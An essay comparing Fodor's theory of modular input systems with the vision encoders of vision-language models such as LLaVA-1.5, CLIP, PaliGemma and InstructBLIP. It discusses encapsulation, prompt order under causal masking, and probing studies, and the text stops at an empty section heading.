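# Are the vision encoders of multimodal models input systems in Fodor's sense?

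## Fodor's input systems and the parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is an artificial neural network that accepts images and text and replies in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Most of them divide the work between two networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model uses those vectors and the user's question to write the answer.

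This arrangement looks much like a theory of the human mind that the American philosopher Jerry Fodor put forward in 1983. Fodor held that specialised mechanisms, which he called input systems, carry out perception without using most of what a person believes or wants. In his account, their results go to general-purpose thought, which can draw on everything the person knows. Whether a vision encoder is an input system in Fodor's sense depends on the details of his theory and of the models.

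### Transducers, input systems and central systems

*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) brought faculty psychology back into serious discussion. This is the old view that the mind consists of many kinds of mechanism, rather than a single power of forming associations that accounts for all of mental life. Fodor's version divides the path from the senses to belief into three stages.

Transducers such as the retina and the cochlea convert light and sound into a form that the mind can compute with. An ideal transducer neither adds nor removes information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains. Transducers deliver a pattern of stimulation at the surface of the body, and input systems use it to work out what Fodor calls "an arrangement of things in the world" (quoted in Müller 2005, *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*). Central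 systems weigh these results against everything else the person knows, settle what to believe, and pass their conclusions to the systems that produce behaviour.

The visual system has to infer what is in the world from the stimulation it receives. A round plate seen at an angle casts an ellipse on the retina, and so does an elliptical plate seen head-on. Because the retinal image fits both, the visual system has to add information, such as assumptions about how shapes project onto a surface. Philosophers call this kind of inference non-demonstrative because the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The system forms a hypothesis about a distant object and confirms it against the data it has, but the hypothesis can still be false. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) explained why organisms have such machinery. The images that reach an organism's senses vary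 far more than the surroundings that cause them, and most of that variation is of no use to the organism. Perception filters it out and gives thought a more stable representation of the surroundings.

Fodor's main claim about perception is that it involves inference, as choosing a chess move does, but is unaffected by most beliefs and wishes, as a reflex is. A reflex involves no inference and happens regardless of what one believes. Someone who trusts an old friend completely will still blink when the friend jabs a finger towards their eye. Choosing a chess move takes reasoning, and it depends on what the player believes about the position and the opponent and even on whether the player wants to win.

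His opponents were the psychologists of the "New Look" movement, Jerome Bruner among them, who stressed the continuity of perception with thought. Fodor believed that they had treated two claims as one. The first is that perception must use some background information, because inference needs premises and the stimulus does not supply enough of them. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that perception can use all the background information a person has. Perception could in principle have access to none of this information, some of it, or all of it. The plate example and others like it rule out "none", and Fodor took the persistence of visual illusions as evidence against "all".

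Central systems, by contrast, must have wide access to information. Fodor modelled belief fixation on the confirmation of scientific theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two features he identified in it. Belief fixation is isotropic, meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other, so botany could constrain astronomy if somebody found the connection. It is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole body of belief, such as its simplicity. A mechanism with restricted access to memory could not fix beliefs in either of these ways. Fodor therefore concluded that central systems are not modular, and he was pessimistic about the prospects for a science of them.

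### The nine marks of modularity

Fodor defined input systems by their job, which is to present the world to thought. That they are also modular was a further claim, and he meant it as an empirical one. He described modularity through nine marks:

1. Domain specificity. The system answers a narrow range of questions, for instance about colour, visual shape or faces.
2. Mandatory operation. The right stimulus switches the system on and it runs to completion, whatever the person wants. An English speaker cannot hear English as mere noise.
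3. Limited central accessibility. The final product may reach consciousness, but the intermediate steps do not.
4. Fast processing. Half a second or less counts as fast. In one experiment that Fodor cited, people matched pictures to a description with 96% accuracy when each picture stayed up for 167 milliseconds.
5. Informational encapsulation. While it processes an input, the system cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind.
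6. Shallow outputs. What the system delivers is cheap to compute and general in content.
7. Fixed neural architecture. The system runs on circuitry of its own in the brain.
8. Characteristic breakdowns. Damage can remove one ability and spare the others, as when a brain injury leaves a patient unable to recognise faces.
9. Characteristic development. The ability appears on a regular schedule, and experience triggers it more than teaches it. Children tend to produce single words at 12 months and complex grammar at 24.

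Modularity in this sense comes in degrees. Fodor writes that when he calls a system modular, he always means "to some interesting extent", so a system can lack a mark or two and still qualify. Some marks matter more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes encapsulation as more or less essential, because it helps to explain several of the others. A system that has no access to a person's goals will run whether or not this serves them, which makes its operation mandatory. A system with less information to search will tend to be faster. If it has access to only a small store of information, it will also do best with conclusions that need little computation, which keeps its outputs shallow.

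Other theorists rank the marks differently. *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?* (Butterfill 2007) collects their views. Max Coltheart would define a module by domain specificity alone, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson deny that modules are encapsulated, and Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie side with Fodor. Butterfill himself objects that a list of marks explains nothing by itself. His example is Ken Cheng's experiments, in which lost rats found their bearings from the geometry of their surroundings but could not use other cues that they use for other purposes. Calling the rats' sense of place encapsulated names this limitation without explaining it.

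The complaint has less force against a vision encoder, because engineers designed its wiring and anyone with the design can see why a given piece of information does not get in. But it still raises a good question about whether the other marks accompany encapsulation in a machine, as Fodor thought they did in people, since a machine could easily have one mark without the rest.

### Encapsulation and cognitive impenetrability

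A system is informationally encapsulated to the extent that, while processing an input, it can use only that input and whatever the system itself stores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that information the system looks up during processing does not count as part of the input. Otherwise every system would count as encapsulated, since one could call anything it consulted an input.

Fodor compares a module to a special-purpose computer with a private database. The computer has access to its database and to the current stimulation, but some information that is available to thought must be unavailable to it. A mechanism whose database held everything the organism knew would therefore not be a module. The database can still hold a great deal of knowledge, which matters when the idea is applied to machines. Fodor's standard example, the mechanism that parses speech, contains a grammar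 of the language, including a lexicon, and uses it constantly. This does not breach encapsulation, because the grammar is part of the module's own database.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the usual evidence. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads whose fins fold back over the line, and the other has fins that open outward. The line with the outward fins looks longer. A person can measure both lines with a ruler, become convinced that they are equal, and still see them as unequal. The process that estimates length does not use that belief. Wanting the illusion to go away does not help either. Fodor concluded only that at least some perceptual processes are insensitive to at least some beliefs and desires. The illusion does not show that vision is insensitive to all of them.

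Encapsulation is related to cognitive impenetrability, a notion from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A system is cognitively impenetrable if information in central memory, above all beliefs and desires, does not directly influence its operations. Encapsulation is the stronger property, because an encapsulated system uses no information from outside itself, while a cognitively impenetrable system could still use information from another sense. The McGurk effect seems to be an example. People who watch a video of a mouth forming "ga", with the sound "ba" dubbed over it, hear "da". Hearing speech thus draws on sight, though it may still be unaffected by what the listener believes.

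A defender of Fodor can answer that speech perception is one encapsulated system that takes both sound and sight as input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that answer plausible for the McGurk effect but much less so for the double flash illusion, in which viewers who see one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes. It seems unlikely that a single specialised system handles both flashes and beeps. The same question arises for a network that receives text and pixels together and processes them jointly. One can describe it as a visual system that language has penetrated or as a single system with two kinds of input, and whether encapsulation has failed depends on which description one uses.

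Perception is usually said to be cognitively penetrated, and so not impenetrable, if a belief or desire influences it directly and in a way that makes sense given what the belief or desire is about. Fear that makes someone shut their eyes does not count, because it changes what they see only by changing what reaches the retina. A headache brought on by worry might blur vision, but this does not count either, because the blur has nothing to do with what the worry is about.

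Fodor argued that an experiment must meet three conditions to show penetration. First, the information that influences the system must come from outside it. People recognise words more easily than non-words, but this is not evidence against a language module, because such a module would itself contain a list of words. Second, the information must influence perception itself and not a later judgment. Listeners who respond slowly to implausible sentences may have heard them perfectly well but have trouble believing that anyone would say them. Third, the system under test must be the one people normally use for the task, not a backup they use when the signal is too poor. Guessing a word through heavy noise may be problem-solving more than hearing. Fodor thought that very few experiments met all three conditions, and psychologists still dispute how many of the newer ones do. The conditions apply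 to neural networks with little change, and experimenters can often check them directly in those systems.

### How shallow an output has to be

Fodor calls the output of an input system shallow, but he allows it to contain concepts. Many readers have taken him to mean an output without concepts, such as edges, surfaces and patches of colour. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, depth in Fodor's sense depends on both how much computation the output takes and how specific its content is. The two tend to rise together, because more specific conclusions usually take more computation to reach.

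A dog can be described as a poodle, a dog, a mammal, an animal or a physical object. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues had found that people favour one level of description, the "basic level", which here is "dog". Fodor's explanation, as Müller reports it, is that this is the most abstract level at which members of the category still look alike, as dogs do and mammals do not. A system that works from appearances could therefore identify something as a dog, and Fodor suggested that the visual input system delivers basic categories of this kind. It could not deliver "proton", because nobody can tell by looking, without a good deal of theory, that protons are involved. Shallow outputs may thus contain concepts, provided they are everyday concepts that go with a characteristic look.

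Not all readers of Fodor have kept to this. *On Fodor's Problem*, by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, describes shallow outputs as "non-conceptual or simple-conceptual", which allows outputs such as "dog", though elsewhere Carruthers has taken shallowness to exclude concepts. Fodor himself was not always consistent. The neurologist David Caplan, in a commentary printed with Fodor's Precis, observed that in the 1983 book input systems sometimes settle perceptual beliefs and sometimes deliver something as primitive as a sketch of edges and blobs. Caplan concluded that Fodor's considered view lay between these extremes.

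The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a harder objection. If the visual module can deliver "dog", it could presumably also deliver "poodle" for someone who lives among poodles, or "the king is in check" for a chess player, who sees this at a glance. Putnam saw nothing in the module's structure that would limit the concepts it could deliver. Müller also questions where the concept "dog" comes from, since it is hardly innate and it is unclear how an encapsulated module could build it without help from the rest of the mind.

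For a trained network, the training data solve this puzzle, since they can supply any category that occurs in them often enough. That makes Putnam's objection more pressing. A network trained on a hundred thousand labelled poodles may need no more computation to separate poodles from terriers than to separate dogs from chairs. Its output would then be more specific in content without requiring more computation, so a judgement about whether an encoder's output is shallow has to state which of these two aspects of depth it concerns.

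### Synchronic and diachronic influence

Information can influence a perceptual system while the system is processing an input, which philosophers call synchronic influence. It can also change how the system develops over months and years, which is diachronic influence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, believing that the lines are equal has no synchronic influence on how they look. Researchers have argued for decades over whether the illusion shows diachronic influence.

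In 1966 Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits published a comparison of how susceptible people from many societies were to the Müller-Lyer illusion. Western adults were more susceptible than adults elsewhere, hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari were nearly immune, and within societies children were generally more susceptible than adults. A popular explanation was that people who grow up among straight walls and square corners acquire habits of seeing that produce the illusion. The philosopher Robert McCauley and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued from these data that the visual system is diachronically penetrable. They wrote that the findings do not establish synchronic penetration, or show that adults' visual systems are open even to slow change. The changes seem to happen during a critical period in childhood.

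The data are now in dispute. In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue against the cultural explanation. The illusion survives when the lines are curved and even when dots replace them, as Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reported. This would not be expected if the illusion came from living among straight walls and corners. The distinction between the two kinds of influence does not depend on who is right about the Kalahari, because upbringing can shape a visual system that present beliefs cannot affect.

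Fodor's theory can accommodate such a system. Gabriel Segal proposed the term "diachronic modularity" for modules whose settings vary with the environment in which they develop, as a child's language faculty settles on Japanese or Portuguese. Such a module is encapsulated once its settings are fixed. This somewhat weakens the ninth mark, since experience then does more than trigger a fixed programme. Most accounts of innateness, however, allow the environment to contribute.

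The boundary between the two kinds of influence is sharper in a neural network than in a child. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms its input. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and each new image passes through the same function. Whatever language contributed to the weights is now part of the system, as the grammar is part of the parser, so its effects do not count as penetration under Fodor's first condition on experiments.

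### The parts of a vision-language model

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The standard vision encoder is a vision transformer, which begins by cutting this grid into square patches. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 whose design is typical, scales each image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 × 3). A learned transformation turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a code for the patch's position to that vector.

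These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in this encoder, and in each layer information moves between patches by a mechanism called attention. For every patch *i* the layer computes three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It scores the match between the query of patch *i* and the key of every patch *j*, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted sum of the values:

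output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*, where *aᵢⱼ* is proportional to exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A patch showing part of an ear can thus take in information from patches showing a muzzle and a tail. After many layers, the vector at each position reflects much of the image beyond its own patch.

A small network called the projector maps each of the encoder's vectors into the vector space in which the language model represents words, so that the language model can use it. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the projector has two layers and turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. The language model, or language backbone, receives them in a single sequence with the text tokens, which stand for words and pieces of words, and processes both kinds with the same weights.

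The backbone is also a transformer, but its attention usually has a restriction called causal masking, which lets a token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. In the formula, *aᵢⱼ* is zero whenever *j* comes after *i*. Language models have this restriction because they learn to predict the next token, and access to later tokens would reveal the answer. The order of image and prompt therefore matters. Visual tokens can draw on the question if it comes before the image (text-first order), but not if it comes after (image-first order). This applies to the visual tokens inside the backbone. The encoder has finished by then, and in the standard design it never receives the prompt.

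The encoder's weights often come from contrastive training, a method best known from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images. One network turns each image in a large batch into a vector, and the other does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's vector lies close to its own caption's vector and far from those of the other captions in the batch. Builders of vision-language models typically keep the image network and discard the caption network.

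LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder of this kind. Other encoders learn from images alone, so language has no direct part in setting their weights. Some developers keep training the encoder after joining it to a language model, so errors in the model's written answers also adjust the encoder's weights.

### The proposed mapping

In the comparison with Fodor, the pixels correspond to the output of the transducers, the vision encoder to an input system, and the language backbone to the central systems. No philosopher or machine-learning researcher appears to have defended this mapping in full in print. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) do say that philosophers should study multimodal and modular extensions of language models. They also warn that looking at a model's architecture will not reveal which functional capacities it has. If they are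 right, a component labelled "vision encoder" in a diagram may or may not do what an input system does.

None of the pairings is exact. Scaling a photograph down to 336 by 336 pixels discards detail that an ideal transducer would keep. Fodor's input systems produce hypotheses about objects, whereas an encoder produces a vector for each image patch, and further work is needed to establish whether those vectors amount to a hypothesis about anything. The projector lies between the encoder and the language model and could be grouped with either.

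The backbone fits the role of central system less well than the other parts fit theirs. Attention gives every token access to all of the preceding context, and Fodor expected central systems to have this kind of free access to information, but access to a context is much less than sensitivity to everything one knows. Fodor also treated speech perception, like vision, as the work of an input system separate from thought. A vision-language model has no separate parser, so the network that would have to serve as the central system also works out the grammar of the question. And since the visual tokens continue through all the backbone's layers, some visual processing may take place there too, in which case the encoder could be perfectly encapsulated even though the model's vision as a whole was not.

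The mapping therefore raises three questions that need separate answers:

- Can language reach visual processing while the model is reading an image? This is the question of synchronic penetration, and for Fodor it matters most.
- Did language shape that processing during training? An affirmative answer would show diachronic influence, which is compatible with encapsulation.
- How much information about the scene does the encoder's output already carry? This bears on shallowness, and on whether the encoder stops near "dog" or goes well beyond it.

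Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. A CLIP encoder inside a standard model was trained with hundreds of millions of captions, yet it produces the same vectors for a given image whatever the user asks. Those vectors might encode only shapes and textures, or they might also distinguish breeds of dog and the faces of famous people.

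## What the wiring lets language reach

### The encoder takes only the image

In LLaVA-1.5 and most models like it, the vision encoder computes

*V* = *E*(*I*)

where *I* is the image and *V* is the set of vectors that goes on to the projector. The function has no argument for text, so a question has no way in. Balaji, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Recurrent Tokenization*, illustrate the consequence with a street scene. One user asks for the colour of a traffic light, which depends on a small region. Another asks how many vehicles are turning left, which depends on objects all over the picture. A standard encoder returns the same vectors for both. This holds whether or not language had a part in training. Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, group CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone, because text cannot steer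 either of them while it processes an image. CLIP's image vectors meet text only after encoding has finished.

Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, without running an experiment. It is also a stricter kind of encapsulation than Fodor claimed for people. He concluded from the Müller-Lyer illusion that some perceptual processes are insensitive to some beliefs, whereas a standard encoder is unaffected by the question, the conversation so far and every fact that the backbone stores. Ruthardt and colleagues contrast this with human vision, where words read beforehand can direct attention and so change how a person sees a picture. Defenders of Fodor have to reconcile such effects with encapsulation, usually by treating attention as a change in what vision receives, but a standard encoder has no such effects.

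Words in the picture, such as those on a shop sign, do reach the encoder. They arrive as pixels and are part of the input, so they do not violate encapsulation.

### Visual tokens inside the backbone

The projector applies one fixed function to each encoder vector, so visual tokens enter the backbone as independent of the question as the encoder's output was. From there on, causal masking makes the vector at position *i* after each layer depend only on positions 1 to *i* before it:

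*hᵢ*(layer *n* + 1) = *F*(*h*₁(layer *n*), …, *hᵢ*(layer *n*))

Suppose the street photograph comes first and the user asks either "What colour is the light?" or "How many cars are turning?" The two sequences are identical up to the last visual token. The first layer therefore computes the same vectors for the visual tokens in both cases, and so does every later layer, because its inputs are the same. If the question comes first, the sequences differ from the start, and the first layer can mix information from "colour" or "cars" into every visual token.

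| Vectors | Image, then question | Question, then image |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Same for both questions | Same for both questions |
| Visual tokens entering the backbone | Same | Same |
| Visual tokens after each backbone layer | Same | Can differ |
| Question tokens after each backbone layer | Differ, and can carry information from the image | Differ, and carry nothing from the image |
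| Vector that produces the first word of the answer | Can differ | Can differ |

Putting the question first has a cost, as the fourth row shows: the question tokens can no longer draw on the image.

Most models use the image-first order. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical sequence as a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), then the visual tokens, then the user's question. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) infer that the visual tokens in such models encode only information available from the image. They are nearly right, but they overlook two routes by which language can still reach these tokens.

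Text that precedes an image can change its visual tokens. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared the visual tokens for an image shown alone with those for the same image inside a full prompt, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. When the question came after the image, the average similarity was 0.91. They attribute this small shift to the system prompt, because the attention mask prevents visual tokens from attending to the later question. When the question came before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and similarity in the most affected patches fell to 0.62. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, also found that preceding text changes visual tokens. In a conversation, the visual tokens of a photograph sent in the third turn can attend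 to everything the user and the model wrote in the first two.

Language can also reach visual tokens through the backbone's weights. Visual tokens pass through the same layers as words, and those layers learned most of what they store from text. If the weights link traffic lights with road junctions, that association can affect a visual token even when no text comes before the image. So a visual token deep in the backbone can be independent of the question but still not encapsulated from the language model's knowledge.

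Fodor's definition of a module gives a further reason to separate the encoder from the visual tokens inside the backbone. He requires general features of the architecture to limit a module's access to background information "relatively rigidly and relatively permanently". The encoder meets this requirement because no prompt can give it text input. The backbone's mask is permanent, but what it hides from the visual tokens depends on the order of the prompt.

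Abhinandan and colleagues found that four of the five open models they tested answered better with the image first, though one might expect the reverse, since a person who knows the question knows where to look. The fifth, Gemma-3-27B, showed no real difference. On NaturalBench, a visual question-answering test, they scored questions in groups, and one error failed the whole group. Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.1% of groups right with the image first and 27.0% with the question first. LLaVA-1.5 did worst, answering "Yes" to everything when the question came first.

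To find the cause, they blocked the final position, where the answer begins, from attending directly to one part of the prompt at a time. With the image first, blocking the question lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while blocking the image had no effect, presumably because the question tokens already carried the information needed from the image. With the question first, blocking the question had no effect and blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The question did change the visual tokens, but hundreds of them now separated the question from the answer, and the model barely used the question. Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the lost accuracy. Most developers recommend putting the image first, generally without saying why, and these results suggest a practical reason unrelated to protecting vision from language.

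### Designs that move the boundary

Some models remove the causal mask from the prompt. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a small open model from Google in which attention runs in both directions across the image and the prompt, and causal masking applies only to the answer. Image tokens can therefore attend to the question whether it comes before or after them. The developers wanted the image tokens to help process the question from the start. When they applied causal masking to the prompt, or to both the prompt and the image, the model still worked but did clearly worse.

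This need not conflict with the poor results of question-first prompts. Under a causal mask, putting the question first lets the visual tokens attend to it, but the question tokens then cannot attend to the image, and the question is farther from the answer. PaliGemma lets the visual and question tokens attend to each other and keeps the question next to the answer.

Visual tokens in such models attend to text. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports attention weights for PaliGemma2-10B, a larger successor. On average, a visual token gave each text token a weight of about 0.06 and each visual token about 0.0005. This ratio of 120 to 1 exaggerates the text's total share, because an image takes up far more tokens than a short question. Some of the weight may also have gone to text tokens with little content, and attention weights do not measure what information moved from the text to the visual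 tokens or what it contributed.

Visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions without having access to the question. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) describes models trained by the LLaVA-1.5 procedure in which visual tokens may attend to all other visual tokens, while all other attention stays causal. This was meant to help the patches at the top of the image, which can attend to few or no other patches under the ordinary causal mask. When the image comes before the question, the visual tokens still have no access to the question.

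Other designs bring in language between the encoder and the backbone. The best-known connector that can do this is the Q-Former, a small transformer introduced in *BLIP-2* (2023). It has a small set of learned vectors called queries, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 32 or 64 as the typical number. These collect information from the encoder's output by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one set of vectors and the keys and values from another. The basic Q-Former doesn't use the prompt. When the developers fine-tuned it to answer questions about images, they also fed it the question so that the queries would favour the relevant regions.

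*InstructBLIP* (2023) extended this to instructions in general and reported substantial gains, both on datasets used in training and on new ones. *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (2023) writes the design as a pair of functions. The encoder computes *v*(*i*) and the connector computes *Q*(*t*, *p*, *v*(*i*)), where *i* is the image, *p* is the prompt and *t* is the learned queries, so the prompt is an argument of *Q* but not of *v*.

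Whether language penetrates vision in InstructBLIP depends on whether the Q-Former counts as part of vision. The Q-Former does visual work because it extracts features from an image for a purpose. But it depends on the image only through the encoder's output, *v*(*i*), so language can select and recombine what the encoder delivers without recovering any detail the encoder has lost. If two images gave exactly the same encoder output, no instruction could make the Q-Former distinguish them.

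Language can still achieve a great deal by selecting from the encoder's output. Balaji and colleagues built a connector that uses the question to pick out relevant patches from the output of a frozen encoder (one whose weights stay fixed) and condenses them into at most 32 vectors. They tested it on a retrieval task devised by Ruthardt and colleagues, who had edited small objects into photographs of kitchens, parks and similar scenes. The system receives one picture and the name of an object in it, and must find another picture of the same scene that contains the object. It found the right picture 68.5% of the time using the encoder's own summary of each image, and 92.0% of the time using the connector. Both methods used the same encoder, so much of the information about the small objects must already have been in its output.

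In *Flamingo* (2022), DeepMind kept language further away from the visual vectors. A connector with learned queries, but no access to the prompt, condenses the output of a frozen encoder to 64 vectors. Cross-attention layers inside the language model then let text tokens draw on these vectors without changing them. Language therefore cannot alter the visual vectors, whether the text comes before or after the image, which makes Flamingo's visual side more strictly encapsulated than LLaVA's. Ruthardt and colleagues reversed the connection by letting image patches attend to words inside the encoder, so the encoder's output no longer depends on the image alone.

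### Cropping and zooming

Some recent models can crop or enlarge part of an image while they work on an answer. If a user asks for the name on a distant shop sign, such a model might process the whole photograph, then enlarge the region around the sign and send that crop through the encoder. A sign that took up one or two patches may now take up a hundred, which lets the model read it.

The question clearly influenced what the model can make out by changing the encoder's input from *I* to a region of *I*. The function *E* stayed the same, so if a different question leads to the same crop, the encoder returns the same vectors. The human counterpart is moving one's eyes or stepping closer. Like shutting one's eyes in fear, this changes what reaches the retina, so it does not count as cognitive penetration.

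Cropping also has an effect inside the backbone. The crop's visual tokens come after the question and whatever the model has written so far, so under causal masking they can attend to all of that text, although the encoder still has no access to it. A model that processes the original photograph in image-first order therefore processes the crop in text-first order.

### Whether the encoder tests hypotheses

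Besides being closed to language, an input system must form and confirm hypotheses about the world. CLIP is a simple place to look for this process because it can classify images into categories it was not specially trained on, which is called zero-shot classification.

The user writes a caption for each candidate, such as "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a car". CLIP's text network turns each caption into a vector *tₖ*, and its image network turns the picture into a single vector *v*. The probability of caption *k* is then proportional to

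exp(cos(*v*, *tₖ*) / *τ*)

where cos is the cosine similarity and *τ* is a constant set during training. For a picture of a poodle, "dog" should win. If the user adds "a photo of a poodle", that caption may win instead, although *v* has not changed at all.

In this procedure the hypotheses come from the captions, and a comparison confirms one of them after the image encoder has finished. On this reading, the encoder does only part of an input system's job, because it provides evidence but no hypotheses. One could extend the input system to include the text network and the comparison, but then anyone who can write a caption could decide which hypotheses it considers, and in Fodor's account thought does not supply hypotheses to input systems in this way.

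The encoder can also be seen as doing what machine-learning researchers call amortised inference. During training, a network learns to map images directly to good explanations, so it doesn't have to work out the most likely one afresh for each image. A network that has processed many pictures of plates could map an ellipse on a table to a vector that stands for a round plate seen at an angle. The assumptions needed for the inference would be in its weights. CLIP's contrastive training even compares rival hypotheses, in the form of the captions in a batch, and stores the results in the weights.

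A feedforward network, in which signals run from input to output without looping back, could be making inferences even though it may look like an elaborate reflex, whose "straight-through" connections Fodor contrasted with inference. In *The Modularity of Mind*, he pointed out that two machines can give the same sums although one adds in a single basic operation and the other goes through many steps, so input and output alone do not show which is which. By the same reasoning, a single pass through a network could do what would otherwise take a series of explicit guesses and checks.

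Fodor, however, took a computation to be a transformation of representations that respects relations such as implication and confirmation, and he held that these relations exist only between things that can mean that something is the case. So for the encoder to infer anything in his sense, its vectors would have to represent claims about the scene, such as that the plate is round. We can't tell from a diagram of the wiring whether they do. If they do, the inference is certainly encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1984 passage in which Fodor lists the premises available to a speech parser: acoustic information from the senses, what its internal grammar provides, "and nothing else". The encoder's premises would be the pixels and its own weights.

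### The other marks

The remaining marks of modularity are easier to check, though some of them tell little about a machine.

The encoder's operation is mandatory once it receives an image. It runs through all its layers regardless of the prompt, even if the prompt is an instruction to ignore the picture. The surrounding software still controls whether the encoder receives an image, as a person controls whether their eyes are open.

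The encoder is also fast. It processes all patches in parallel in one pass, while the backbone produces its answer one token at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, this speed comes more from the single pass and the encoder's smaller size (about 300 million weights, against 7 billion or more in the backbone) than from encapsulation. Encoding takes the same time whatever the image shows.

Vision encoders match Fodor's criterion of domain specificity less well. An encoder accepts only pixels, but the same weights process them whether they show faces, printed text, X-rays or bar charts, so it is specialised for a format more than for a subject. Fodor had in mind narrower mechanisms, such as those for perceiving colour or recognising faces.

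Central access to the encoder's intermediate steps is usually limited. LLaVA-1.5 passes the backbone vectors from only the encoder's second-to-last layer. Veikherman and colleagues cite a finding by Fu and colleagues that information that is easy to recover from an encoder's middle layers may have no influence on the model's answer. But designers can also send the backbone vectors from several depths of the encoder, as in Qwen3-VL. This gives the backbone more access to early visual processing than Fodor's account allows central systems to have.

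Selective breakdown partly follows from how these models are built. If the encoder is deleted, the model cannot process images but can still write. In Flamingo, the language model's original weights stayed frozen, so its abilities with text should survive intact. This loss resembles blindness more than the selective disorders that interested Fodor, such as the inability to recognise faces. Whether damage to part of an encoder would have such specific effects depends on what its units have learned.

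### Whether encapsulation by design is trivial

A sceptic can object that lacking a text argument is too weak a test for encapsulation. The routine that shrinks a photograph to 336 by 336 pixels has no text argument, and neither does a program that decompresses image files. By that standard, most of the subroutines ever written are encapsulated, so we learn little from finding that a vision encoder is too.

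Fodor's comparison of a module to a computer with a private database does not exclude routines such as image resizing. The resizing routine uses only its own instructions and the image, and it can't access the user's question, although the backbone can. A stand-alone image classifier might not qualify as a module, because it isn't part of a wider system that has more information.

The resizing routine makes no inferences, since it needs no hypothesis about what the image shows. In Fodor's terms, it is closer to a reflex than to perception. So the sceptic is right that encapsulation alone shows little, and the comparison with an input system has to rest on how much the encoder infers about the scene despite its isolation.

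Isolation from the user's question matters more for a vision encoder than for a routine that decompresses a file. The question would hardly help the routine, because there is only one correct result. An encoder has to compress a scene into a limited set of vectors, and which details are worth keeping depends on what the user wants to know. Access to the question could therefore improve the encoder's output, just as knowing the true lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines would improve a person's perception of them if vision could use that knowledge. The isolation also limits what a better prompt can do. Telling a model with a standard encoder to look more carefully may change how the backbone uses the encoder's vectors, or lead the model to crop the image, but it cannot change the vectors for the original picture.

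## Reading the encoder's output to see how shallow it is

### Two tests of depth

In Fodor's theory, a shallow output takes little computation and has general content. Both measures need adjusting for a network. An encoder with 24 layers runs all of them on every image, so it does the same amount of computation whether its output amounts to "something brown" or "Boston terrier". We can instead measure the computation a piece of information takes by counting how many layers the encoder needs before a simple method can recover that information from its vectors. Generality is easier to test, by checking how far down a sequence such as animal, mammal, dog, terrier, Boston terrier a picture can be classified from the output alone.

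The simple method is usually a linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). A researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it and typically averages each image's patch vectors into one vector *h*. A logistic regression then learns weights *w* and a constant *c* for the formula

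*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *c*)

where *p* is the probability that the label applies and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe can only weigh and add the numbers in *h*. If it succeeds on new images, the encoder must have done most of the work.

Probes can still mislead, so researchers add controls. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) repeats the probe training with shuffled labels, because a probe that could learn arbitrary labels would reveal little about the encoder. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies hazards at construction sites, uses 355 pairs of images and never splits a pair between training and testing, so the probe cannot succeed by recognising a scene.

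Simple content does appear in earlier layers. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports that units in vision transformers progress from colours in early layers to objects in late ones. Broad categories also appear before the final layer. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* used single layers of ResNet, an older type of image network, to predict brain responses, and the predictions from its middle layers already separated living things, other objects and background scenes. This fits Fodor's expectation that general content takes little processing.

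### How specific the categories are

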